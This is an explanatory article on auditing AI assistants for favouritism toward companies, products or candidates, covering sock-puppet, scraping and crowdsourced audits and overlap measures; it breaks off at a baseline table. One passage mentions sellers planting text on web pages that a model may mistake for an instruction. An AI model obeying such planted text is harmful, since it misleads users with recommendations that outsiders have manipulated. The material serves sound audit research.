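# How to test whether AI assistants steer users toward particular companies, products or candidates

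## What it means for an assistant to steer users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that have learned to write from huge collections of text. People use them to look things up, get work done and decide what to buy, and a smaller number ask them about elections. Someone who asks for a recommendation usually gets a few names out of the many the assistant could have given. If those names consistently favor certain companies, products or candidates, they could affect what people buy and how they vote. Researchers test for this by asking assistants large numbers of questions and by running experiments on people who read the answers.

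*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026), an audit of shopping advice from September 2026, compares two answers to the question of which phone has the best camera. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above many Google search results, named the Oppo Find X9 Ultra, calling it "widely rated as the best overall camera phone". ChatGPT named the iPhone 17 Pro Max, introducing it with "my pick right now is".

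The two systems recommended cameras from different manufacturers, one Chinese and one American, in answer to the same question. This difference alone is not evidence against either system, because "best camera" has no single right answer and the audit found that ChatGPT often names different products when someone repeats a question. The answers also differ in form. Google's summary attributes the verdict to reviewers in general, while ChatGPT states a personal preference, as it did in most of its product recommendations in the audit.

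### How an assistant arrives at a name

A language model writes one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. Training sets those probabilities. The developer adjusts the model until it predicts well how the training texts continue, so if thousands of reviewers praise a phone, its name becomes a likely continuation of a sentence about good phones. Further training then rewards the kinds of answer the developer wants.

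That later training can be specific to shopping. For ChatGPT's "shopping research" feature, OpenAI further trained a small GPT-5 model and graded it on the percentage of products in each response that met the user's requirements, such as price, colour or material. A model could score 100% while naming the same brand every time, if that brand's products met the requirements.

A model's training stops at some date and doesn't cover phones released later, so assistants also search the web. In this step, called retrieval, the assistant sends search queries, receives pages and adds their text to the material the model writes from. The user sees little of this process. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues queried OpenAI's model through the API, which lets programmers access it from their own software, a search returned about 37 pages on average and the finished answer cited about three. Nobody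 outside the company can tell how much the other pages contributed.

The provider adds material of its own. It normally places instructions ahead of the user's message, which the user does not see, on matters such as tone, when to search and what to refuse. It may also add what it has stored about the user. A help page, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search*, lists what goes into ChatGPT's choice of products:

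- the request itself, with any saved memories and custom instructions
- product data, such as prices and descriptions, from merchants and other third parties
- the response the model generates before it considers any new search results
- OpenAI's safety standards and product policies

The third item means that what the model learned in training can still influence the choice, even when the assistant has fresh pages to work from. OpenAI doesn't say how much weight each item gets, only that its importance varies with the request. For example, a budget of $30 makes price count for more.

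In the last step, the model words the answer, including how many products it names, in what order, and whether it calls one the best. ChatGPT also writes short labels for some products, which can mislead a hasty reader. According to OpenAI, "Budget-friendly" might mean that reviewers often mention good value, even if the product isn't the cheapest. Because the model picks words with some randomness, asking the same question again can produce a different recommendation.

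### Where a tilt can enter

Five things can bias an assistant's answers toward a company, product or candidate: the training data, the retrieved pages, the provider's instructions, paid placement, and pages that outsiders write for the model to find.

Training data favours whatever people have written about most. Famous brands have more reviews, news coverage and forum threads than obscure ones. National origin may matter too. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models with more than 2,000 questions on ten topics. The American models, GPT and Gemini, markedly favoured American entities whichever type of consumer the question imitated, while the Chinese model, DeepSeek, was more balanced. Training data is an obvious possible cause, but comparing finished models cannot separate the effect of the text they learned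 from and the effect of later rounds of training.

When an assistant retrieves web pages, their slant carries over into its answer, and commercial agreements affect which pages it can reach. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google both have deals for real-time access to Reddit, and that OpenAI's partnership with the publisher Axel Springer makes Politico and Business Insider articles available in ChatGPT. States United, a US organisation that works on elections, examined nearly 1,000 AI answers about voting in six states. It found that Wikipedia was the dominant source for questions about candidates, and that answers to those questions were often incomplete. A candidate with a sparse Wikipedia article would presumably be at a disadvantage, whatever the model had learned in training.

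A provider's rules can determine whether its assistant recommends a specific option. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a voter in Los Angeles County who photographed her ballot, which listed dozens of local contests, and asked Anthropic's assistant Claude whom to vote for. Claude at first declined. A rule requiring such refusals favours no candidate, but a provider could also use rules to promote a partner or its own products. Providers apply these rules through hidden instructions or training, and the user cannot tell which.

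Paid placement is the most familiar of the five. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI showed labelled advertisements below some ChatGPT answers and stated that they did not influence the answers, while Google could show advertisements inside AI Overviews in some markets. OpenAI also has commercial partnerships, and one version of its shopping help page says that these do not influence product results. Another version omits this assurance, but the omission does not show whether partnerships influence the results in practice.

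Finally, outsiders can influence what an assistant recommends without the provider's consent. Sellers rewrite their web pages so that assistants are more likely to cite or recommend them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Some people go further and insert text that the model may mistake for an instruction. OpenAI says its shopping research avoids low-quality and spammy sites, but a well-made page can still be written mainly to influence a model.

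An assistant could recommend an iPhone for several reasons. Apple's phones appear often in its training data, and the reviews it retrieves may rate them highly. A rule, a payment or a well-optimised web page could also lead to the same recommendation. The answer alone therefore seldom reveals its cause, and it does not reveal intent, because a bias from training data can arise without anyone wanting it.

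### Favouritism and steering

An assistant steers users when it moves their choices toward an entity, such as a company, product or candidate, whether or not anyone intended it. This effect on people is distinct from favouritism, which is a property of the assistant's answers. An assistant shows favouritism when it names, ranks or praises an entity more than a stated baseline warrants. The baseline is the share or rank the entity would get from an assistant that did not favour it, for instance its market share.

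An assistant can favour a brand without steering users toward it. Suppose that 100 people ask an assistant which phone to buy, and it puts brand A first in 60 of its answers. Brand A has 30 percent of the market, so the assistant favours it relative to market share. But these users treat the answer as one opinion among several, and the only people who buy A are the 30 who would have bought it anyway.

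Now suppose the assistant puts A first in 30 of the 100 answers, in line with the market. These users normally buy from a shop that does not stock A, so only 10 of them would have chosen it without the assistant. After reading the answers, 25 choose it, so the assistant has moved 15 people toward A without favouring it.

Even a large audit of answers therefore cannot establish steering, nor can a jump in a brand's sales establish favouritism. *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research finding that consumers reject about six in ten of the products that AI shopping assistants suggest, so a product named in an answer often goes unsold. The other four in ten do not measure steering either, because people would have picked some of those products without help.

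Whether an answer shows favouritism depends on the baseline used to judge it. Rienecker and colleagues use a related term, "entity-perception bias", for a model's tendency to systematically favour certain brands and cultures over comparable alternatives, but it is hard to decide what counts as comparable. One of their examples is a question about which airlines have the best reputation for on-time flights. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, listed Delta, Alaska and Hawaiian, then Japan Airlines and All Nippon Airways. Three of the five are American, which looks like a strong tilt compared with the American share of the world's airlines but might be no tilt at all compared with a punctuality ranking. The phone answers raise the same difficulty, because a brand can lead in sales without leading in camera tests.

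### Why a short answer matters more than a page of links

A traditional search engine can also favor some companies or candidates in its ranking, but its page of links shows their competitors too. If bias moves a phone from first place to fourth, the user can still see it, and the pages behind the other links may disagree with the top one. If an assistant names only two phones, the same bias leaves that phone out of the answer. Disagreement between reviewers may also disappear, because the model merges their pages into one text.

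Providers offer this narrowing as a convenience. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes undecided web shoppers jumping between tabs and reading the same "best of" lists, and presents ChatGPT as the solution. But jumping between tabs also let shoppers notice when the lists disagreed. Rienecker and colleagues describe language models as the first, and often final, interface between users and what the world has to offer.

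The effect may be smaller than this suggests. A user can ask an assistant for alternatives or for its reasons, which a page of links does not allow, and an AI Overview still has the ordinary search results underneath it. An assistant whose picks change from one request to the next also spreads its recommendations over more brands than a fixed ranking would. Only experiments on people can show whether they follow a conversational answer more readily than a list.

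### How many people ask

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how often people seek product advice in actual conversations, but its data are already old, ending in July 2025. It classified a representative sample of conversations and found that roughly 2 percent were requests for product and service recommendations. At that time, more than 700 million people a week were exchanging over 18 billion messages with ChatGPT, according to the Fuqua School of Business' *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?*. If the 2 percent held for messages as well as conversations, that would be around 360 million messages a week.

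A newer estimate is far higher. Profound, which sells brands data on their visibility in AI answers, put the "commercial" share of ChatGPT conversations at 19.2 percent in 2026. It also estimated that the average active user's commercial conversations had risen from 0.38 to 0.54 a week. Profound's "commercial" category appears to be much broader than requests for a recommendation, and the company gains from a large number. The rise per user is more credible than the level of commercial use, and the difference between the 2 percent and 19.2 percent figures does not show a trend.

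Surveys of American shoppers before the 2026 holidays disagree about how many planned to use AI. Bennett (2026), in *Retail chief calls AI ‘magic’ as shoppers turn to chatbots*, reported that the National Retail Federation, a trade group, found that 49 percent of consumers planned to use AI to help with holiday purchases. According to Sataua (2026), in *Tech companies want AI to shop for you*, a Bank of America survey the same month found that 72 percent of Americans did not plan to use it for holiday shopping. Gibson (2026), in *Consumers more willing to use GenAI for gift recommendations*, noted that the research firm Gartner asked 1,004 US consumers in August about gift recommendations, and 34 percent were very or extremely willing to get them from AI. All three surveys measured intentions, and a respondent could count a price comparison as "using AI" in one survey and not in another.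 Between a quarter and a half of American shoppers seem to have planned to use AI.

Far fewer people ask about voting. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 US adults in October 2026, shortly before the midterm elections, and 8 percent were using chatbots for election information. Most of this group wanted candidates' positions or a fact check, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com. That 40 percent is about 3 percent of all adults, enough to matter in a close race if the advice favored one side and people followed it. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a survey of 1,000 US adults, 63 percent were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them decide on a candidate.

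Dutch figures are somewhat higher, though the question was looser. Before the 2025 parliamentary election, the research consortium AlgoSoc asked 1,220 citizens how likely they were to seek AI advice on candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten said they were likely to, as did 17.2 percent of those aged 18 to 34 (AlgoSoc, *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI*, 2025).

Counting only the people who ask a chatbot also understates how many could encounter biased answers. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of US adults use chatbots, but six in ten read the AI summaries in search results. Someone who types a question about phones into Google may get a recommendation from an AI without asking for one.

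### The three questions

The evidence on steering has to answer three questions, and each calls for a different kind of test.

1. Is there favouritism? An auditor collects many answers, counts which entities they name and how, and compares the counts with a baseline.
2. What causes it? Here the auditor has to change one thing at a time, such as the brand name or the retrieved pages, and see whether the answer changes with it.
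3. Does it change what people choose? This takes experiments in which some participants see tilted answers, others do not, and the researchers compare what the two groups pick.

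## Audit methods inherited from search and recommender research

Economists who wanted to know whether landlords and employers discriminated by race could not watch them decide, so they sent matched applicants and compared the replies. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) traces this method to the research unit of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, which developed it in the 1970s. In a common later version, researchers write CVs with equal education and experience, put the name Emily on some and Lakisha on others, and decide at random which employer receives which. If the CVs with the name Emily get more interviews, the name is the cause, because nothing else differs systematically.

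Some tests send actors instead of letters, which makes the results harder to interpret. Two people who apply for a mortgage in person differ in many ways besides race, and researchers who expect discrimination may subtly produce it. Text is easier to hold constant. Because assistants also take text, an auditor can send an assistant a pair of counterfactual queries, such as two product descriptions that are identical except for the brand name.

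Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was among landlords in general, not how any one landlord behaved. A search engine or an assistant may serve most of a country, so an auditor tests that one system many times. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its inner workings and possible effects.

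Commercial favouritism in computer rankings is older than the web. American Airlines launched a reservation system called SABRE in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the US were using it to book flights on most airlines. American's staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, even when it was not the best match, so the company chose sorting criteria that suited its own flights, such as particular connecting points. Its president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that American had built the system to display its own flights first and gain market share as a result. In 1984 US regulators required operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

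### Five ways to audit an algorithm

The SABRE rule allowed what Sandvig and colleagues call a code audit, in which researchers read the program's code. This can show what the designers wanted the system to optimise, but it seldom shows what the system will do, because that also depends on the data it receives. Reddit published much of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed publicly about what one part did. Publishing code also helps spammers. There is even less to read in a language model, because its preferences are stored in numbers set by training rather than in written rules.

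In a user survey, researchers ask people what a system showed them, or ask them to share their queries and results. This captures ordinary use without disturbing the platform, but it cannot establish causes. If poorer users report worse results, they may have asked different questions. People also misremember what they saw. Screenshots and browser extensions solve that problem, but they still don't show why users got different results.

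In a scraping audit, a script sends many queries and records the responses. This method suits descriptive claims, such as the share of answers that name a given brand. The script doesn't simulate a user, so it reveals little about what someone with an account and a history would see. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021) treats querying through an API as a sixth method, separate from scraping. An API makes collection easier, but it provides only the data the provider chooses to expose.

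A sock-puppet audit uses programs that impersonate users. The auditor controls every trait of the fake accounts and can change one at a time, so this method most resembles the Emily and Lakisha test. Its weakness is that scripted accounts may not behave like real users. In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues also feared that fake accounts would break the US law against unauthorised computer access, and thought the design unworkable in most important cases. A US court decision in 2018 eased that fear by allowing researchers to breach platforms' terms of service for research.

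They preferred crowdsourcing, in which paid or volunteer testers run assigned queries and pass on the results. The accounts are real, and a person using a website normally is unlikely to break the law. But testers cost money, and the auditor can't choose or fully observe their histories.

Researchers have used these designs most often on search engines. In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 audits and found that 25 concerned search, 12 advertising and 8 recommendation. Code audits were rare.

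### A sock-puppet audit, step by step

In *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), an extended version of their 2013 study, Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues investigated which facts about a user change Google's results. Comparing two people's results would not answer this, because Google constantly updates its index, its data centres can return different results, and it runs experiments on its users. Even identical users can therefore get different pages, so the procedure has to remove or measure these differences.

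1. Build the accounts. To test the effect of gender, the researchers created one account registered as female, one as male and one as "other", plus a second female account identical to the first. Everything else about the accounts was the same.
2. Choose the queries. They used 120, drawn mainly from Google's list of the year's popular searches, with some health topics added.
3. Send each query from every account at the same moment. All the traffic went to one data centre from neighbouring internet addresses, so neither the time nor the place could differ.
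4. Wait 11 minutes before the next query. Someone who searched for "hawaii" and then for the clothing shop "urban outfitters" got results about the chain's Hawaiian stores. This carry-over disappeared after about ten minutes.
5. Repeat the whole set daily for 30 days.
6. Compare the accounts, then subtract the noise.

For the comparison, the researchers used the Jaccard index, which is the number of results that two lists share divided by the number of different results in both lists together:

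J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

On the Jaccard index, identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Two lists of ten that share nine results score 9/11, or 0.82. A second statistic, Kendall's tau, measures whether the results come in the same order.

A duplicate account shows how much results differ between identical users, so auditors can subtract that variation from the difference between groups. Suppose the male and female accounts differ in 14 of every 100 results, and two identical female accounts differ in 10 of every 100. Only the remaining 4 could be due to gender.

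With this correction, only logging in and location made a measurable difference. Gender, age, browser, search history, clicks and browsing history had no effect above the noise. In one test, accounts ran 24 news searches a day for a month and always clicked on the same outlet, but Google still did not rank that outlet higher.

The researchers also recruited 200 real Google users. Each time one of them searched, two fresh accounts sent the same query in parallel. The users' results differed from the fresh accounts' results more often than the fresh accounts' results differed from each other. The gap was 11.7 percent of results on Google and 15.8 percent in a similar test with 100 Bing users. A manual check suggested that most of Google's personalisation reflected location.

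These figures date from 2012 and 2013, so they are weak evidence about Google today, but the method is still useful. The same project also showed that twin accounts can differ in ways the auditor never intended. Nine of 22 machines that the researchers rented in Virginia received heavily altered results, full of British links, apparently because Google had placed their IP addresses in the UK.

Scripted accounts have another weakness, which Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, tried to fix. An auditor who compares a young progressive puppet with an older conservative one usually changes both the profile and the clicking, and cannot tell which of them the platform responded to. Their solution was to have a language model operate each account from a fixed description of a person, called a persona. Copies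 of the same persona behave according to the same rules, while the age, gender or location visible to the platform varies. The quantity of interest is

Δ = E[Y | signal s₁, behaviour π] − E[Y | signal s₀, behaviour π]

where Y is some property of the content the account receives, such as the share that is political, and E is its average. The behaviour π is the same on both sides, so only the signal can explain a difference.

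The experiment used 1,120 such accounts on X, with 14 personas, for 24 days starting at the 2024 US election. Averaged over all personas, changing the visible trait had almost no effect. Within individual personas, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, but they went in different directions and largely cancelled out in the average. An audit of assistants could miss favouritism in the same way if, for example, a model promoted a luxury brand to one type of customer and withheld it from another.

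### What the system pushes and what the user seeks

A puppet that clicks on every recommendation and ends up watching extreme videos does not prove that the recommender is at fault, because a person with the same history might have found more extreme videos unaided. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to separate the recommender's effect from users' own preferences.

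The researchers began with the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 users, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, four bots logged in to YouTube and watched the first 60 videos in that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules instead. One took the top video in the sidebar, one took a random video from the sidebar, and one took a random video from the homepage. With repetitions, this produced 1,304 viewing sequences.

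The calculation is again a subtraction. Each video has a partisanship score based on its channel, and

preference = score of the user's own path − score of the rule-following path

A positive number means the user sought out more partisan videos than YouTube was offering. The number was positive for all three rules. It was small for centrist users and grew with the amount of far-right material a user watched, so the recommender moderated what the heaviest viewers watched. When bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations adapted within about 30 videos, while the homepage took longer.

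The result has three limitations. YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, so the result does not rule out steering by the earlier version. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. Finally, the "user's own path" reflects YouTube's influence as well as the user's preferences, because these people were seeing its recommendations when they made their original choices.

The design would suit shopping assistants well. An auditor could give an assistant the purchase histories of loyal Apple customers and compare the phones it names with the phones those customers went on to buy. If 90 percent of them bought iPhones and the assistant named an iPhone first in 80 percent of its answers, it would be recommending Apple less often than they chose it, even though the 80 percent figure alone would look like a strong tilt.

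### Amazon's own brands

Amazon sells its own brands, such as Amazon Basics, alongside competitors' brands, and it controls how they are all ranked. In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) tested whether Amazon favours its own products. For this crowdsourced audit, 184 frequent Amazon shoppers installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw. The extension captured 228,281 results from 3,019 searches, all typed by people who were actually shopping.

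Amazon's brands appeared higher up than other products, but they were also cheaper on average and had more than twice as many reviews. A good ranking might favour them for those reasons alone. The researchers therefore fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each feature on a product's position while holding the others constant:

position = α × (Amazon brand) + β × (sponsored) + γ × (other features) + a constant for each search

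The other features included price, ratings, delivery speed, stock and how closely the product's title matched the search. The regression has a constant for each search, so it compares products only with others on the same results pages.

Amazon's brands ranked 6.16 positions higher than competitors before the researchers added the other features to the regression, and 3.84 positions higher afterward. So over a third of the raw gap reflected things that shoppers plausibly want, and the rest remained unexplained. A sponsored slot was worth about 6.5 positions in the same regression. Other well-known brands, such as Duracell and Pampers, had no clear advantage, which makes it less likely that Amazon was simply rewarding familiar names.

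The remaining 3.84 positions do not prove favouritism, because Amazon knows how often shoppers click on and buy each product, and the researchers did not. If Amazon's batteries sell better than their price and ratings would predict, a neutral algorithm could also rank them higher. Every audit that uses "rank at equal content" as its baseline has this problem, because auditors can equalise only the content they can see.

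Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, partly avoids the problem of hidden product quality by looking for sudden changes in rank. Hidden qualities make the level of favouritism hard to measure, Waldfogel argues, but they rarely change overnight. In September 2023 the EU designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which brought it under rules against favouring its own products. In data on more than 8 million search results, the rank advantage of Amazon's products fell from 30 positions to 20 shortly afterwards, while other major brands kept their positions. That drop is hard to explain by product quality. Both gaps are much larger than 3.84 positions, perhaps partly because Waldfogel could control for only basic product features.

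An audit's results also depend on which parts of a page it covers. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (2024) collected over 100,000 recommendations from the pages of 5,352 battery products, 17 of which were Amazon's own. Amazon's batteries averaged 520 recommendations each in sponsored slots and 46 in ordinary ones. An audit that excluded the sponsored slots as advertising would have missed most of the recommendations for Amazon's batteries.

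None of this shows whether shoppers lost out. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports a later field experiment that hid Amazon's brands from shoppers, who turned to products that were similar in most observable ways.

### The product Alexa puts in the basket

Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, is a closer precedent for ChatGPT than a page of search results because it picks a single product. When a customer asked to buy something, Alexa described one item, often gave a short reason, and added it to the customer's basket. *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) compared those picks with Amazon's desktop search results.

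The researchers ran a twin test in which only the channel differed, voice or browser. A program turned each of 1,000 queries into speech and played it to an Amazon Echo speaker while a browser simultaneously ran the same search on Amazon's Indian site. Both used the same account, internet address and delivery address. The researchers also repeated 100 of the queries 14 times over two weeks and found the results fairly stable.

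Alexa chose the top result from Amazon's desktop search in only 32 percent of cases. For 251 queries, it described its choice as "a top result", but only 19 percent of those products ranked first on the desktop, and 66 were not on the first page. In a survey of 100 people, 62 percent took the phrase to mean the first result.

A single pick also raises the stakes for sellers. Dash and colleagues assumed that 35 percent of shoppers click on the first desktop result and that attention falls by the same proportion at each step down. Relative to first place, a product at rank r then gets exposure of

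0.65^(r − 1)

so the fourth product gets about 27 percent as much attention as the first. On Alexa, the chosen product gets all of the exposure and the others get none.

The researchers then showed the 100 participants pairs of products for 30 queries on which Alexa and desktop search had returned different products. They preferred the desktop result in 73 percent of the choices. That suggests Alexa's picks were often worse for the customer, although the participants were mostly men in their twenties who were not spending their own money.

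The audit shows that Alexa departed from a baseline, but it does not establish favouritism because it does not show that the departures benefited any particular company. It left Amazon's private labels for future work. The baseline is also debatable, since Amazon might have good reasons to choose differently for someone who cannot see a screen.

### What has to change for assistants

The twin-account method assumes that identical accounts receive nearly identical answers. That was a safe assumption for Google. In a pilot test by Hannák and colleagues, two identical browsers got lists with an average Jaccard index of 0.998, though the order varied more. Assistants are far less consistent. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026), an audit by the marketing company Unusual, cites an index of 0.50 to 0.61 when the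 same prompt ran 30 times in one day. Two lists of six brands that share only four would score 0.50. With that much variation, one duplicate account is not enough, and an auditor has to repeat every question often enough to estimate how frequently each brand appears.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues applied controls from this earlier research in their audit of shopping advice. They sent each of 117 questions to every system three times, typically about two hours apart, and shuffled the order each time. For each visit to the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, they used a fresh browser profile with no login and an internet address in the Netherlands. They sent the same question to the company's API within 0.28 seconds of receiving the website's answer. Three repeats are enough to show that answers change, but too few to determine whether a brand appears in 40 or 60 percent of them.

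An assistant's free-text answers are harder to measure than search results. A results page has ten links in a fixed order, and a script can count them. An assistant writes paragraphs, in which it may recommend one phone, mention a second as too expensive and refer to a third by an abbreviated name. Auditors now use language models to read the answers, but these models make mistakes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues checked their model's labels against answers that people had annotated. Jack and colleagues had two models from different companies read every answer, and counted a brand only when both models found it. The two models' lists of recommended brands had a Jaccard index of only 0.65 to 0.67, so the choice of model can change an audit's result. A model might also recognise famous names more reliably than obscure ones, which would make an assistant look more biased toward big brands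 than it is.

Conversations are even harder to audit because an assistant is supposed to take earlier messages into account, whereas Hannák and colleagues could wait 11 minutes between searches to keep one from affecting the next. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 82 percent of ChatGPT's shopping recommendations and 94 percent of Gemini's came with a question to the user, so an audit that stops after the first answer covers only the opening of many conversations. To continue, the auditor has to decide what the user says next. A fixed script keeps the twins identical but may not fit the question the assistant asked. A language model playing the user, as in the experiment on X, can respond sensibly, but the twins' conversations may then diverge by chance.

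Finally, assistants can remember information about users, which may change what they recommend. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users to paste set questions into their own accounts, and put the same questions to the same models through the API, without any information about the user. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 percent of the time through the API, but only 35 percent of the time in users' accounts. An audit that used only the API would have greatly overstated how often these users saw Tesla recommended. Memory may not fully explain the difference, because the consumer apps also add hidden instructions that the API lacks. A third group using the same apps without logging in would have helped to separate the two effects.

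Wang and colleagues also tried to imitate real accounts with three kinds of sock puppet. Two placed strangers' old conversations before the question, and the third gave the model a short description of the user. Answers produced with the descriptions came closest to the variety found in real accounts and sometimes exceeded it. However, a puppet's answers could be as varied as those in real accounts and still favour different companies.

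Auditors could instead build up memory in real accounts by holding the same conversations in each. But *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, found that the system initiates far more memory updates than the user does, so two accounts with the same conversations might end up with different memories. In that case, an auditor who then changed one trait would be comparing accounts that already differed.

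## Measures, baselines and statistical error

An audit of an assistant produces hundreds or thousands of written answers. To find out whether they favour a brand, the auditor extracts the names from each answer, reduces them to a number such as a percentage, compares that number with a baseline, and calculates how much of the difference could be due to chance. A mistake at any step can create apparent favouritism or hide real favouritism.

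### From an answer to a list of names

The simplest method is to search each answer for names on a prepared list. In *Don't Measure Once*, Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026) used lists of 32 to 51 names per market to test how consistently four AI search systems answered Swiss consumers' questions. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but it misses abbreviations and any brand the auditor forgot to include. It can also count brands that an answer doesn't mention. For example, the sports list includes the shoe brand On, and a search for those two letters would also find them inside many ordinary words.

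Language models handle abbreviations and unexpected names better. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) used a model to list the brands in every answer for *The Popular Get More Popular*, their audit of brand recommendations in Italy. They then merged spelling variants by hand. To check the model, they read 30 answers themselves. Of the 157 names it extracted from those answers, 151 were correct, a precision of 96 percent. It missed 2 of the 153 brands in the answers, so its recall, the share of real mentions it caught, was 99 percent.

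Rienecker and colleagues ran their extraction model five times on each answer and kept the five entities with the most votes. A human reviewer then merged duplicates such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". Voting removes random slips, but not a misread name that the model repeats in all five runs. A human check of fifteen questions per topic found no disagreements.

Answers look less consistent than they are when different names for the same product are counted separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products, so they described their overlap figures as lower bounds.

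Auditors should calculate precision and recall separately for famous and obscure brands, because a model may recognise famous names more reliably. If obscure brands seldom appear, this takes more than 30 answers.

### Measures of how often an assistant names a brand

The most common measure is the mention rate:

mention rate of brand k = answers that name k at least once / all answers

A stricter one is the first-place share:

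first-place share of brand k = answers that put k first / all answers

The auditor has to decide in advance what "first" means, because an assistant may list three phones and then call the third its favourite. The auditor also needs a rule for answers that name no brand, because leaving them out raises every brand's share.

Mention rates are hard to compare with market shares because they can add up to more than 100 percent. If five phone makers each have a fifth of the market and an assistant names all five in every answer, each has a mention rate of 100 percent and a market share of 20 percent, even though the assistant treats them all alike. First-place shares can't add up to more than 100 percent, so they can be compared with market shares. Another option is to divide the number of times the answers name a brand by the number of times they name any brand. Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying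 Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, uses the same calculation for websites that AI search systems cite, and notes that a site can gain a high share by appearing many times in a few responses.

The slope of mention rate on popularity summarises a whole market in one number. Monaco and colleagues fitted a straight line through one point per brand:

mention rate of k = a + b × log₁₀(1 + v)

Here v is the average monthly number of Google searches for the brand's name in Italy. If b is 1 percentage point, a brand with ten times as many searches appears in one more answer out of 100.

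The slope depends heavily on which brands the auditor includes. In the main analysis, which covered every brand that at least one of three systems had named at least five times in a sector, the slope without web search was 0.87. It rose to 1.61 when the researchers counted only brands that the system being measured had itself named at least ten times. Slopes from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same rule for including brands.

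Counterfactual queries call for a different measure, the rank difference. The auditor gives the model several product pages to rank, changes the name on one of them, and calculates

rank difference = rank under the other name − rank under the real name

averaged over all pairs. If a page comes fourth under an invented name and third under its real one, the difference is +1, so the real name helped. Monaco and colleagues used five pages and chose a target that had ranked near the middle in a trial run, because a page that is already first cannot rise. They also rotated the order of the pages so that each appeared equally often in each position.

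### Measures of how similar two lists are

The Jaccard index, the overlap measure used in the search audits, needs a rule for answers that name no brands. Counting two empty lists as a perfect match would make an assistant look consistent about brands it never mentioned. Schulte and colleagues left such pairs out and scored a pair as 0 if only one list was empty.

The Jaccard index also ignores order. Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. As Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, explain, the calculation starts with the agreement at each depth d, which is the number of items that both lists have in their first d places, divided by d. The overlap is a weighted sum of these agreements:

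RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + p × A₂ + p² × A₃ + …)

The persistence p lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to lower places.

Suppose an assistant answers "Apple, Samsung, Google" and later "Samsung, Apple, Google". The Jaccard index is 1, its maximum, although Apple and Samsung have swapped places. If the second answer is "Apple, Samsung, Oppo" instead, the index falls to 0.5, although the top two are the same. Rank-biased overlap, by contrast, is higher for the second pair of answers (0.90) than for the first (0.63), with p = 0.9 and scores rescaled so that identical lists get 1.

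The rescaling matters because the formula is defined for endless lists, while an assistant may name only three brands. If the sum stops at the end of the lists, two identical lists of length k score only 1 − pᵏ, which is 0.27 for three names and 0.41 for five. Schulte and colleagues used this truncated sum without rescaling it. Their scores for brands on consecutive days averaged 0.19 to 0.30, which they read as evidence that the order of brands shifts considerably. But these averages are weak evidence about order, because two identical lists of three would have scored 0.27.

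Many answers name several options without ranking them. An assistant that writes "Sony, Canon and Nikon are all good choices" has produced a three-way tie. Corsi and Urbano show that breaking ties by an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order, makes two lists look more alike than they are, because the tied items end up in the same order in both. One of their solutions is to average the agreement over every possible order of the tied items.

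Neither overlap measure detects favouritism. If an assistant always named Apple first and filled the other four places at random, its answers would overlap little even though it strongly favoured Apple.

### Five baselines

To see how much the baseline matters, suppose that five brands make a product and brand A has 40 percent of sales. An auditor asks an assistant ten questions, each about a different use of the product. A does best in expert tests for three of these uses, but it is the best match for six of the questions when their other details, such as budget, are considered. The assistant puts A first in 60 percent of its answers.

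| Baseline | Fair first-place share for A | View of fairness |
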